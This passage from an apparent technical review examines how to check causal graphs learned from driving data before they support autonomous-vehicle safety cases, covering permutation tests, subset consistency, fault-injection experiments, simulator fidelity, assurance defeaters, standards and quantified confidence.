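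Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap runs. Their own average was only 0.561. The study covers models with up to about a billion parameters and three simple language tasks, and tests only one family of circuit-finding methods. The instability it found also differs from the kind found in driving logs, because researchers can experiment on every connection inside a network and don't have to guess at hidden common causes. They still have to choose the inputs, decide what to change the signal to, and set a cut-off for importance.

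## Can data or experiments refute a learned graph?

An arrow can be stable across repeated runs and still be false. To find out whether a graph is wrong, an analyst has to derive a prediction from it that could fail and test that prediction with data or an experiment.

### Is the graph better than a shuffled one?

The data may contradict some of the independences that a graph implies. But independence tests give false alarms at an unknown rate, so even the true graph will have some apparent violations, and the analyst needs to know how many are too many. Eulig and colleagues answer this by comparing the graph with shuffled versions of itself:

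1. List the independences that the graph implies under the causal Markov condition (each variable is independent of its non-effects, given its direct causes).
2. Test each one on the data and count the violations.
3. Shuffle the names of the variables, leave the arrows where they are, and count again. Repeat this, for example, 1,000 times.
4. Calculate the share of shuffled graphs that have no more violations than the original. This is the first p-value.
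5. Calculate the share of shuffled graphs that are equivalent to the original. This is the second p-value.

Shuffling makes the comparison fair, because every shuffled graph implies the same number of independences, with the same numbers of conditioning variables.

If the second p-value is above 5%, the test is uninformative, because too many shuffled graphs imply exactly the same independences. If it is 5% or less but the first p-value is above 5%, the test has falsified the graph, because the graph is no better than a random one. If both are 5% or less, the data corroborate the graph but do not verify it.

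The four-variable driving graph is too small for this test. It implies only that collision is independent of fog and of dropout, given late braking. Of the 24 possible shuffles, 2 (8.3%) are equivalent to the original, so the test is uninformative however many drives we record. Adding worn brake pads as a third cause of late braking makes the graph testable, because only 2 of its 120 shuffles are equivalent to it. The table shows what the test would find for this larger graph and four wrong versions of it, if every independence test gave the right answer. The second p-value is 5% or less for all five graphs.

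| Graph | Violations | First p-value | Predicted late braking with the second sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 0 of 7 | 1.7% | 12% |
| Reverses fog → dropout | 0 of 7 | 1.7% | 9.1% |
| Reverses dropout → late braking | 1 of 7 | 3.3% | 14.6% |
| Omits fog → dropout | 2 of 9 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| Swaps late braking and collision | 3 of 7 | 6.7% | 12% |

The three graphs that give wrong predictions all pass the test. The only graph that fails has collisions causing late braking, which is absurd, but it still predicts 12% because it correctly shows fog as the only direct cause of dropout. A graph can therefore pass and still be wrong about the arrow that a safety claim depends on.

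Eulig and colleagues tried the test on three real data sets, using graphs that experts accept or that follow from how the system works:

| Data | Variables | Records | Implied independences violated | First p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in human immune cells | 11 | 853 | 8% | 3.1% |
| Fuel consumption of car models | 6 | 398 | 50% | about 0% |
| Delays in a cloud application | 39 | 432 | 22% | about 0% |

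Rejecting every graph with more than 5% violations would have ruled out all three, although they were clearly better than shuffled graphs.

Learned graphs did less well. On the protein data, NOTEARS and CAM, which allows nonlinear effects, each learned graphs from half of the cells. These graphs were not significantly better than shuffled ones on the other half, while LiNGAM's graphs passed. Schkoda, Faller and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out* that other researchers have challenged the accepted protein graph, so it is not a perfect standard either. On simulated data, the average p-value was below 5% for all three methods, even though CAM's graphs averaged 3.8 errors per true arrow.

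### Tests that are almost certain to pass

Eulig and colleagues urge caution about applying their test to learned graphs. Algorithms such as PC build a graph from independences they find in the data, so finding the same independences again is no evidence that the graph is right. A test result can support the graph only if the algorithm did not use it and it does not follow from the results the algorithm did use. Testing on held-back records, as Eulig and colleagues did with the proteins, avoids reusing the same chance patterns. But if two effects nearly cancel, tests on the held-back records will also wrongly find independence.

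Faller and Janzing (2025), in *On Different Notions of Redundancy in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical Models*, work out which tests are still informative. Take the collider dropout → late braking ← worn pads. PC can identify it by testing the three pairs, which shows that dropout and worn pads are independent and that each is associated with late braking. The analyst could then run two more tests:

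- Are dropout and late braking dependent given worn pads? They must be, by the laws of probability, given what PC has already found. This test is almost certain to pass, even if the graph is wrong.
- Are dropout and worn pads dependent given late braking? The graph implies this if faithfulness holds, but the laws of probability do not. This test could fail, so passing it is some evidence for the graph.

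Sometimes none of the independences are informative. Suppose an algorithm takes the variables in time order and draws an arrow between two of them if they are dependent given all the other variables before the later one. Every independence that the graph implies then follows from the tests the algorithm has run. Only the dependences that the graph implies could expose an error, but the permutation test checks only independences, so on the same data it would find few violations, however bad the graph was.

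Uninformative tests can also outweigh informative ones. Suppose that dropout affects late braking, that night affects neither, and that one test wrongly links late braking to night. By the laws of probability, a second test must then be wrong too. Four of the six possible tests on these three variables then agree with the true graph, but five agree with the chain dropout → late braking → night, so an analyst who simply counted agreements would choose the wrong graph.

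Faller and Janzing also learned graphs from the protein data. None matched the accepted graph, and the informative tests revealed a larger share of errors than the uninformative ones did.

### Learning the graph from fewer variables

Another check is to leave out variables instead of records. *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2023) runs the same algorithm on several subsets of the variables and tests whether the resulting graphs could all be parts of one larger graph.

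For example, suppose that vibration on rough roads causes dropouts, but the car also drives more slowly there, so vibration and late braking look unrelated. PC could then learn two different graphs:

- From dropout, late braking and worn pads, it learns dropout → late braking ← worn pads, which implies that a second sensor would help.
- From dropout, late braking and vibration, it learns late braking → dropout ← vibration, which implies that a second sensor would make no difference to late braking.

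Even without knowing the true graph, the analyst can tell that at least one of these graphs is wrong. Resampling the drives would probably not reveal the problem, because vibration and late braking would look unrelated in almost every sample.

Faller and colleagues turn this into a score. It is the share of variable pairs for which the algorithm's conclusions conflict, counting only pairs for which it yields a testable conclusion about one variable's effect on the other. They tested the score on 100 simulated data sets with RCD, a relative of LiNGAM that allows for hidden common causes. The graphs often conflicted even though RCD's assumptions held. Data sets with more conflicts tended to have more errors in the full graph, with a correlation of 0.52 after adjusting for how densely linked the true graph was. When they used the score to choose between two settings for RCD, the chosen setting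 was at least as good as the other 72% of the time.

The score tests the algorithm rather than a particular graph, so the full graph may be right even if the smaller ones conflict. Faller and colleagues also give no threshold for an acceptable score. And an algorithm can get a perfect score by being rigid. One of their examples sorts the variables by a simple statistic, draws an arrow between every pair in that order, and allows for a hidden common cause of every pair. Its graphs never conflict, but they also never determine the size of any effect. Similarly, if experts impose a time order that fixes the direction of every arrow, the smaller graphs cannot conflict over direction. The check would also miss the unlogged load on the onboard computer, which creates the same false link in every subset that contains dropout and late braking.

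Schkoda and colleagues add the missing threshold. They hide the relationship between two variables, predict it from graphs learned without one or the other, and compare the prediction with the data. For example, one graph might leave out collision and show dropout → late braking, while another leaves out dropout and shows late braking → collision. Together they imply that dropouts lead to collisions only through late braking. The car braked late on 49% of the drives with a dropout. If collisions occur on 5% of late-braking drives and 0.1% of the others, about 2.5% of drives with a dropout should have a collision. If the logged rate is 6%, one of the graphs is probably wrong, perhaps because dropouts also affect steering.

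Schkoda and colleagues judge whether the error is acceptable by comparing it with the error of a second prediction made without the graphs, for example one that adjusts for the same number of randomly chosen variables. If the graphs don't improve the prediction, the analyst should reject the algorithm's output. In simulations, prediction errors increased with the number of mistakes in the graphs. The method cannot always make a prediction, and for DirectLiNGAM it failed to make one in 23% of cases.

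### Causal-Fuzzer

The paper *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* uses learned graphs to guide a search for failures, and also reports checks on the graphs themselves. Its program, Causal-Fuzzer, looks for simulated traffic situations in which Baidu's Apollo driving software has a collision or fails to reach its destination:

1. It runs a scenario and records 39 yes-or-no variables at successive moments. Of these, 32 show whether another vehicle is in each of 32 areas around the car, five describe what the car is doing, and two show whether the car or another vehicle has caused a collision.
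2. It uses LiNGAM to learn a graph from these records.
3. It keeps the scenario for further use if it led to a violation. It may also keep one whose graph has a new combination of arrows.
4. It changes the routes and speeds of the other vehicles and runs the scenario again. About half of the time it favours the vehicles with the largest estimated effects, and otherwise it chooses at random.

The paper also counts the different combinations of arrows from traffic to the car's actions and treats the count as a measure of how sufficient the testing has been. The table shows averages over four types of road scenario, with two ten-hour runs of each.

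| Method | Violations found | Traffic–action combinations | Scenarios run up to the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 7.5 | 111.1 | 78.8 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 36.4 | 132.6 | 93.4 |
| DoppelTest | 42.4 | 150.1 | 71.5 |
| Causal-Fuzzer | 98.4 | 183.3 | 32.1 |

Causal-Fuzzer found more than twice as many violations as the next best method. These results are useful even if every learned graph is wrong, because each violation is a recorded run that engineers can examine. Engineers still have to work out who was at fault, since the total includes collisions that another vehicle caused.

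The results do not show that the arrows are causal. When the researchers replaced the guided changes with random ones, the average fell to 52.6 violations, so the guidance helps. But they did not compare it with a simpler rule, such as changing the nearest vehicle. A ranking based on plain correlations might work just as well.

The number of combinations covered is also a poor measure of whether testing is sufficient. On a straight two-way road, random testing covered 181 combinations and found 7 violations, while Causal-Fuzzer covered 155.5 and found 110. In the version with random changes, coverage fell by only 3% but violations fell by almost half. An engineer who stopped testing when new combinations became rare could therefore miss many failures.

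Foster and colleagues raise the more basic objection that learned graphs used in testing reflect what the system does, including its bugs. If Apollo never reacts to vehicles in one of the 32 areas, the learned graph will have no arrow from that area to any action. Only someone who knows how Apollo should behave would recognise this as a fault.

### The checks on 200 graphs

The researchers checked 200 of the learned graphs with DoWhy, a software library for causal analysis, and concluded that the graphs were accurate. Even before looking at the checks, we have reason to doubt this, because the data do not fit LiNGAM's assumptions. A yes-or-no variable can't be a weighted sum of its causes plus independent continuous noise, because the total has to be exactly 0 or 1. The records are not independent either, since a vehicle behind the car at one moment will usually still be there at the next.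 And if a run has only one collision, the arrows into the collision variables may depend on only a few moments.

The checks themselves are weak evidence:

| Check | Average result |
|---|---|
| Permutation test | p = 0.001 |
| Independence test | p = 0.001 |
| Mean squared prediction error | 0.112 |
| Adding a random common cause | p = 0.918 |
| Removing a random part of the data | p = 0.869 |

The permutation test shows that the graphs were much better than shuffled ones, but shuffled graphs may have been easy to beat. With only two other vehicles, for example, most of the 32 areas could stay empty for the whole run, so their columns in the data would never change. A graph that leaves those columns unconnected has a large advantage over its shuffled versions, because shuffling moves some of its arrows to them. The paper describes no separate data for this test, so it may have tested the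 graphs on the same records they were learned from.

The independence result is unclear because the paper does not explain which variables it tested. A p-value of 0.001 is normally strong evidence that two variables are dependent. That counts against the graphs if they imply that the variables are independent, but supports the link if the graphs connect them. The paper nevertheless treats the low value as a sign of accuracy.

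The prediction error of 0.112 has no baseline for comparison. For a variable that is "yes" 10% of the time, always predicting 0.1 gives a lower error of 0.09.

The last two checks are refutation tests, which test whether the estimate changes after an alteration that should not affect it, so a high p-value is a pass. Such tests can expose an unstable calculation, but a wrong graph can easily pass them. In the driving example, an analyst who leaves out fog predicts late braking on 9.1% of drives. Adding a coin toss as a common cause of dropout and late braking hardly changes this figure, and neither does removing a random tenth of the drives. The wrong prediction passes both tests because neither change accounts for fog, the missing common cause.

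### Testing an arrow by experiment

An experiment can distinguish between graphs that fit the data equally well. In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault and observe the result. To test whether sensor dropout causes late braking, they could toss a coin before each simulated run and blank the forward sensor if the coin lands heads. The coin toss breaks any connection between dropouts and their usual causes, so a difference in late braking between the two groups of runs must come from the injected fault or from chance.

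In five of the eight equivalent driving graphs, late braking causes dropout, so injecting dropouts would have no effect on late braking. If late braking becomes more common, the engineers can rule out all five. In two of the other three, dropout causes fog, which is physically impossible, so only the true graph is left.

The number of runs needed depends mainly on how common the outcome is. In the driving example, late braking should occur on 28% of runs with an injected dropout and 12% of the others. About 195 runs give an 80% chance of detecting this difference at a significance threshold of 0.05. At 13 minutes per drive, the average in the CARLA study, this would take about 42 hours on one machine. Collisions are much rarer and, at the rates used earlier, should occur on about 1.5% and 0.7% of runs. Detecting that difference takes about 5,500 runs, or 50 days.

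An experiment that finds no effect needs to be interpreted as carefully as a missing arrow. If late braking occurred in 12% of the runs in each group, with 195 runs in total, the 95% confidence interval would still include an increase of about 9 percentage points.

A single arrow is also harder to test than a total effect. If injected dropouts lead to more collisions, they may do so entirely through late braking. To test for a direct arrow from dropout to collision, the engineers would also have to keep braking the same in both groups. The injected fault may also change more than one variable. For example, cutting the sensor's power might reduce the load on the onboard computer. Schkoda and colleagues mention this problem and cost as reasons not to rely entirely on interventions.

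### Does the simulator match the road?

An intervention in a simulator shows what causes what in the simulator. Foster and colleagues tested whether the model of car affects how many traffic rules a driving program breaks, by switching from a Lincoln saloon to a small BMW. They used a score in which 1 means no infraction and 0.5 means hitting a pedestrian. Two programs trained in the Lincoln scored about 0.11 lower in the BMW. A third program, which receives the exact positions of other road users and should drive any car equally well, scored 0.013 higher in the BMW.

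That last effect was statistically significant, but it had nothing to do with driving skill. Some scenarios started the car where it was already committing an infraction, such as just in front of a red light. This happened less often with the BMW because it is smaller. These starting positions were unrealistic, so the arrow from car model to infractions was real in the simulator but would not exist on a road.

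How far engineers can trust a simulated result depends on which parts of the causal mechanism are simulated. If the car's real software runs in the simulator, injecting a sensor dropout tests how that software responds, although the simulator must still model the traffic and brakes accurately. A simulated test of fog → dropout relies on a model of how fog affects the sensor, so it mostly tests the designers' assumptions, unlike a fog-chamber test of the real sensor.

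Road data can reveal a mismatch with a simulator, but the comparison is imprecise when the conditions are rare. In the driving log, the car braked late on 8 of the 40 clear drives with a dropout. A simulated rate of 20% would match this exactly, but with only 40 drives, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 36%. If engineers injected dropouts on 200 clear-weather runs with a real car on a test track, they could measure the rate there to within about 6 percentage points. They would still have to show that the track runs resemble ordinary driving.

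## What should a learned graph have to show before it counts in a safety case?

Reruns and experiments can expose a wrong graph, but engineers also have to decide how many checks are enough. They already have assurance rules for relying on a test result or a piece of software, and most of these rules also apply to learned graphs.

### What assurance practice asks of evidence

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a stricter way to build safety cases, in which engineers search for defeaters as systematically as they search for hazards. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence is too weak, such as the analyst having tried only one value of α. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a track test in which injected dropouts had no effect on braking. Engineers can't remove every doubt, so they try to find each credible one and either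 answer it or knowingly accept it as too small to change the decision.

Evidence also has to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure of this is

[P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)] / [P(e|c) + P(e|¬c)],

where e is the evidence, c is the claim and ¬c is its opposite. A value near 1 means strong support, and zero means none. Suppose the claim is that fog causes dropout and not the reverse, and the evidence is a learned graph that fits the driving log. The fit would be just as good if the arrow pointed the other way, so the value is zero. An arrow that appears in 99% of bootstrap runs does equally badly against the defeater that a hidden common cause produced it, because a hidden cause could easily give the same percentage. But if a fog-chamber test had a 95% chance of showing dropouts when fog causes them and a 5% chance otherwise, a positive result would score 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby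 generally prefer rough ratings such as low, medium and high to exact figures.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates claims about "something measured" from claims about "something useful". For a learned graph, the measured claim might be that Tabu search with BIC returned four particular links from a log of 1,000 drives. Anyone can check that by running the program again. The useful claim might be that fog is the only common cause of dropout and late braking, which follows from the search result only if several conditions hold. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) recommends stating such conditions in a separate "sideclaim", because they are often the main source of doubt. For a graph, they would include that there are no hidden common causes and that drives were not selected for the log based on how they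 ended.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that engineers record why they raised or dismissed each defeater, what they assumed, and how much it could weaken the argument. It also warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters. Engineers could easily raise these against learned graphs, for example by adding a random common cause, which almost any graph survives. To find more serious defeaters, they can start from *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which classifies doubts found in published safety cases, or from the generic templates in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021).

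People who build a safety case tend to look for support for it. Outside reviewers are a good defence against this, but according to Bloomfield and Rushby, they usually join late. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends bringing in outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws. For a learned graph, such a reviewer should see the plan before anyone runs the algorithm, while settings can still be added to it.

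### What the standards cover

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars, covers confidence in software tools. Engineers rate each tool by whether a malfunction could affect safety and how likely they would be to prevent or detect it. According to Siemens, which sells engineering software, these two ratings give one of three confidence levels, and tools at the lower two need further qualification. Before qualifying a tool, engineers record its configuration, its intended use and the environment it runs in, according to Bagnara's *The Qualification of Software Tools*. A causal discovery program that supplies a risk figure would probably get the lowest confidence level, because few people would notice a wrong graph.

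However, tool qualification is about malfunctions. It might catch a bug that stops hill climbing from reversing arrows, but a bug-free program will still link dropout to late braking if nobody logs the load on the onboard computer. A result that changes with the column order isn't a malfunction either. The current edition of the standard is from 2018, and Omnex (2026), a consultancy, expects the next one in the second quarter of 2028.

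ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI systems installed in cars. According to its scope, it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods, which would include a program for learning a graph. ISO has marked the document for revision. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous systems, makes the safety case the central document throughout a system's life, according to *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021).

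The published scopes of the two ISO documents don't mention learned causal graphs, and Assurance 2.0 is a general method with no special rules for them. Some research on safety cases for machine learning uses causal models differently. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) uses a hand-drawn one to show how gaps in training data lead to weaknesses in a model, which certain inputs turn into failures. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists causal explanation as one of five types of argument.

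### Carrying doubt into the argument

*Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) argues that safety engineers should not rely on a single estimate of measures such as accuracy. The same applies to the prediction that a second sensor will reduce late braking to 12% of drives. Even if the graph is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval from 1,000 independent drives is 9.6% to 14.4%, so the log does not support a claim that the rate will be below 13%. With 10,000 drives in the same proportions, the interval is 11.2% to 12.8%, which is just enough to support the claim.

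That interval leaves out doubt about the graph. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a simple way to include it:

R = P_ok · R_ok + (1 − P_ok) · R_¬ok,

where P_ok is the probability that the argument is right, and R_ok and R_¬ok are the risks if it is right and if it is wrong. Suppose engineers are 90% sure of the driving graph. If it is wrong, they assume that the second sensor will make no difference and late braking will stay at 14.6%. The average is then 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 14.6%, or about 12.3%. It stays below 13% until their confidence falls to 62%, but by then there is a 38% chance that the claim is false. The average is useful for estimating total harm, but a claim with a fixed limit also needs the probability that the rate will exceed it.

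Another method is to test how much the whole safety case depends on one doubtful item. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) describes a project whose safety case had already been released when a piece of test equipment turned out to have been out of calibration. Safety cases usually have a tree structure, which doesn't show that several branches depend on the same equipment or person, so Hobbs and his coauthors labelled each piece of evidence with who produced and approved it, when, and with what equipment.

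One test of this approach used a train control system's safety case, which had 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence. A program detected that one approver had signed off a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it. It then searched for her other approvals and found that they covered almost all the verification reports. Casting doubt on all of them reduced confidence in the top claim by 67.68%.

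When several pieces of evidence each support a claim on their own, Hobbs and colleagues combine them with the formula

confidence = 1 − (1 − k) · Π (1 − x_i v_i),

where x_i is the confidence in each piece of evidence, v_i is how strongly it supports the claim, and k is the confidence without any of it. Suppose a learned graph, an expert's review and a simulation each give 70% confidence that fog causes dropouts. With k = 0, the formula gives 97%. But the same expert may have supplied the constraints for the graph and designed the simulator's model of fog. If all three are right or wrong together, the confidence is still only 70%. Labels on the evidence would reveal this, and for learned graphs they should also name the data set, the software version and the source of each constraint.

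### Objections to putting numbers on confidence

Experts often can't give accurate probabilities, and software can combine several rough guesses into a figure with many decimal places. High confidence is also hard to reach. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examined a small part of an argument about cyberattacks, in which seven components all had to hold. Reaching 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component.

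That result comes from multiplying the confidences or adding up the doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use, because both give very low figures for almost any large argument, whatever its structure. Their new method accounts for how the claims are related, for example whether they cover separate hazards or support the same point in different ways.

Graydon and Holloway (2016) raise a more serious objection in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They examined 12 methods of calculating confidence and found that they can give implausible results. In one example, the claim that a system is safe depended on a complete list of hazards, yet reducing confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence in safety only from 89.996% to 86.404%. A safety case that uses a learned graph could have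 the same problem if doubts about missing variables barely affect the final figure.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that engineers should check the logic and answer the defeaters before calculating anything. They would reject the argument as soon as they saw that the hazard list was almost certainly incomplete. Their method multiplies by the confidence that the list is complete, so if that were 85%, confidence in safety would be 76.5%. Nešić and colleagues trace some of the implausible results to methods that require a probability that the conclusion is true even if a premise is false. They calculate a lower limit that doesn't need that probability. Hobbs and colleagues treat the starting figures as rough and look only at how much the result changes.

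Verbal estimates of risk can be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion. Numerical estimates can also mislead, as when managers relied on them before the Challenger disaster despite their engineers' concerns about the seals.

A single probability also can't distinguish balanced evidence from no evidence. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses subjective logic, which has separate values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If the driving log is the only evidence about whether fog causes dropout or the reverse, nearly all the weight should go to uncertainty. Confidence values are most useful for finding the doubt that would most weaken the safety case, but nobody has validated them well enough to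 make a figure such as 95% the pass mark for a learned graph.

### Seven requirements

The following requirements are a synthesis of the research on causal discovery and assurance, and no standard contains this list.

| Requirement | Defeater it answers | What counts as failing |
|---|---|---|
| Record every choice before seeing a graph | The analyst picked settings that suited the claim | A missing choice, or a later change without both results |
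| Rerun with a grid of reasonable settings | Another competent analyst would get a different graph | An arrow the claim needs disappears or reverses, and no other evidence supports it |
| Recalculate the claim under every surviving graph | A different graph fits the data but breaks the limit | The unfavourable end of any confidence interval is past the limit |
| Account for rare failures and selection | There were too few failures to reveal a link, or the log kept only some drives | An effect the data can't exclude would break the claim, or nobody knows how records entered the log |
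| Try to refute the graph with unused data | The graph fits only the records that produced it | A prediction fails, or no available test could have failed |
| Test each arrow the claim needs by experiment | A hidden common cause produced the association | The experiment finds no effect, or is too small to exclude a result that breaks the claim |
| Monitor the system after release | The roads, software or drivers have changed | A rate passes a limit set in advance, or the system changes and nobody repeats the analysis |

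The record should also include the claim, its limit, and what evidence would rule out a graph. Only physics, the order of events or an experiment can rule one out. Unless the team fixes this rule in advance, it could find reasons to rule out only the graphs that contradict its claim.

The experiment has to make the same change that the safety claim describes. Injecting dropouts shows what happens when they become more common, but a second sensor is supposed to prevent them. If the injected dropouts cause late braking, that confirms the arrow from dropouts to late braking. It does not directly measure how often the car would brake late without any dropouts, which a trial with a prototype second sensor would measure.

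Engineers monitoring the system should compare the rate of late braking in each kind of weather with the graph's predictions, which are 40% in fog and 5% otherwise. Burton points out that a measured failure rate depends on the conditions in which people use the system. If fog increased from 20% to 30% of drives, the predicted overall rate with the second sensor would rise from 12% to 15.5%, so a higher measured rate would not necessarily mean that the graph was wrong. If the weather stayed the same but the sensor made no difference, the true overall rate would be 14.6%, and about 1,300 drives would give an 80% chance of distinguishing it from the predicted 12%.

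When accidents are rare, a mistake takes far longer to discover. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, with no other information, a system that has run for n hours without a failure has only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without one. If engineers already have strong grounds for thinking that the system has no critical faults, those n hours can support a prediction of about 10n hours without a failure. They can then release a few systems and expand as experience accumulates. A learned graph can contribute to those grounds only if it has passed the other checks.

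### How much to ask of each graph

Aviation already adjusts its demands to the risk. Rushby (2017) notes that DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has 71 objectives for the most critical software, 33 of which require independence. Its Level D, for much less critical software, has 26, with independence for only five. Learned graphs could have a similar scale based on how engineers use them:

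| Use of the graph | Minimum requirements |
|---|---|
| Suggesting hazards | A record of choices |
| Choosing tests | A record and a grid of reruns, with tests for links that appear in any run and some tests chosen at random |
| Diagnosing faults | A record, a grid, and a comparison with faults that technicians have confirmed |
| Estimating risk | All seven |
| Leaving out a factor | All seven, with an upper limit on the factor's possible effect |

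A graph also needs more support when the outcome is more severe, so one that predicts brake failure needs more than one that predicts tyre wear. Engineers also have to recheck the requirements whenever someone reuses a graph. If a team learned a graph to suggest hazards, it may have only a record of choices to support it, and anyone who later uses it to estimate risk should first put it through the other six checks.

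### An example argument

Suppose engineers have a log of 10,000 drives in the same proportions as before. The second sensor exists only as one laboratory sample, so they can't yet test it on the road. All the results below are invented.

**Claim.** With the second sensor, the car will brake late on fewer than 13% of drives, in the same mix of weather as in the log.

**Argument.** Fog is the only common cause of dropout and late braking, and the second sensor prevents all dropouts. The late-braking rates without a dropout therefore apply to every drive.

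As evidence, the engineers have a predicted rate of 12% from the log, with a 95% interval of 11.2% to 12.8%. They also have a grid of 32 analyses, fog-chamber tests of both sensors and the design documents for the recorder.

| Defeater | Reply | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| The team picked settings that suited the claim | An outside reviewer approved the plan in advance, and the links between fog, dropout and late braking appear in all 32 graphs | Yes |
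| The arrows may point the other way | Fog made the sensor drop out in the chamber, and time stamps show that dropouts begin before the car should brake | Yes |
| The recorder may have lost some drives | The number of records matches the car's own count of journeys | Yes |
| The second sensor may drop out in the same fog | It kept working in fog thick enough to stop the existing sensor | Yes, for fog of that thickness |
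| An overloaded computer may cause both dropouts and late braking | Nobody logged the load | No |

The last defeater is serious because the claim has little margin. Drives without a dropout contribute 7.8 percentage points to the predicted 12%. The other 4.2 points come from the 14% of drives that had a dropout, assuming the car would have braked late on 30% of them even with a working sensor. If the true figure were above 37%, the prediction would exceed 13%. Allowing for sampling error, even 32% would be too high.

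An overloaded computer could easily make that much difference, so the engineers can't accept the claim yet. They could log the load on future drives and adjust for it, or show from the design that braking runs on a separate processor that the load can't slow down. They could also claim a limit of 14%, which would leave more room for a hidden cause. But the limit should come from an analysis of how much late braking is tolerable, so they shouldn't raise it just because the evidence falls short.

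### Cost, and the alternative of an expert's graph

Running the grid takes mostly computer time. Records and labels take more human effort, and Hobbs and colleagues found entering theirs by hand tedious, though software could collect most of them. Experiments will usually take the most work. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests prioritizing defeaters by how much damage each could do, how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to resolve. In the example, the engineers should start with the computer's load, because checking the processor design might take only an afternoon.

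Sometimes a direct trial makes the graph unnecessary. Once the engineers can fit the second sensor to test cars, about 8,500 drives would give them an 80% chance of showing that late braking is below 13%, if the true rate is 12%. That is fewer drives than the log contains, and the trial doesn't depend on any assumption about common causes. For very rare failures, a direct trial would take too long. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing an aircraft system to a failure rate of one in a billion hours would take around 115,000 years. A graph could help there by connecting common events to rare ones, but the arrows into the rare events would have the least data supporting them.

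Engineers could also ask experts to draw the graph. This avoids the choice of score, search method and column order, and experts can include a variable that nobody logged. But experts disagree and overlook things. The fault tree for the failed pump, for example, left out an effect of harsh conditions. An expert's graph therefore needs the same checks, except that graphs drawn separately by several experts replace the grid of algorithms.

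A graph drawn by experts has one advantage in testing. If the experts drew it without looking at the log, the engineers can use the whole log to try to refute it, whereas they have to hold some records back to test a learned graph.
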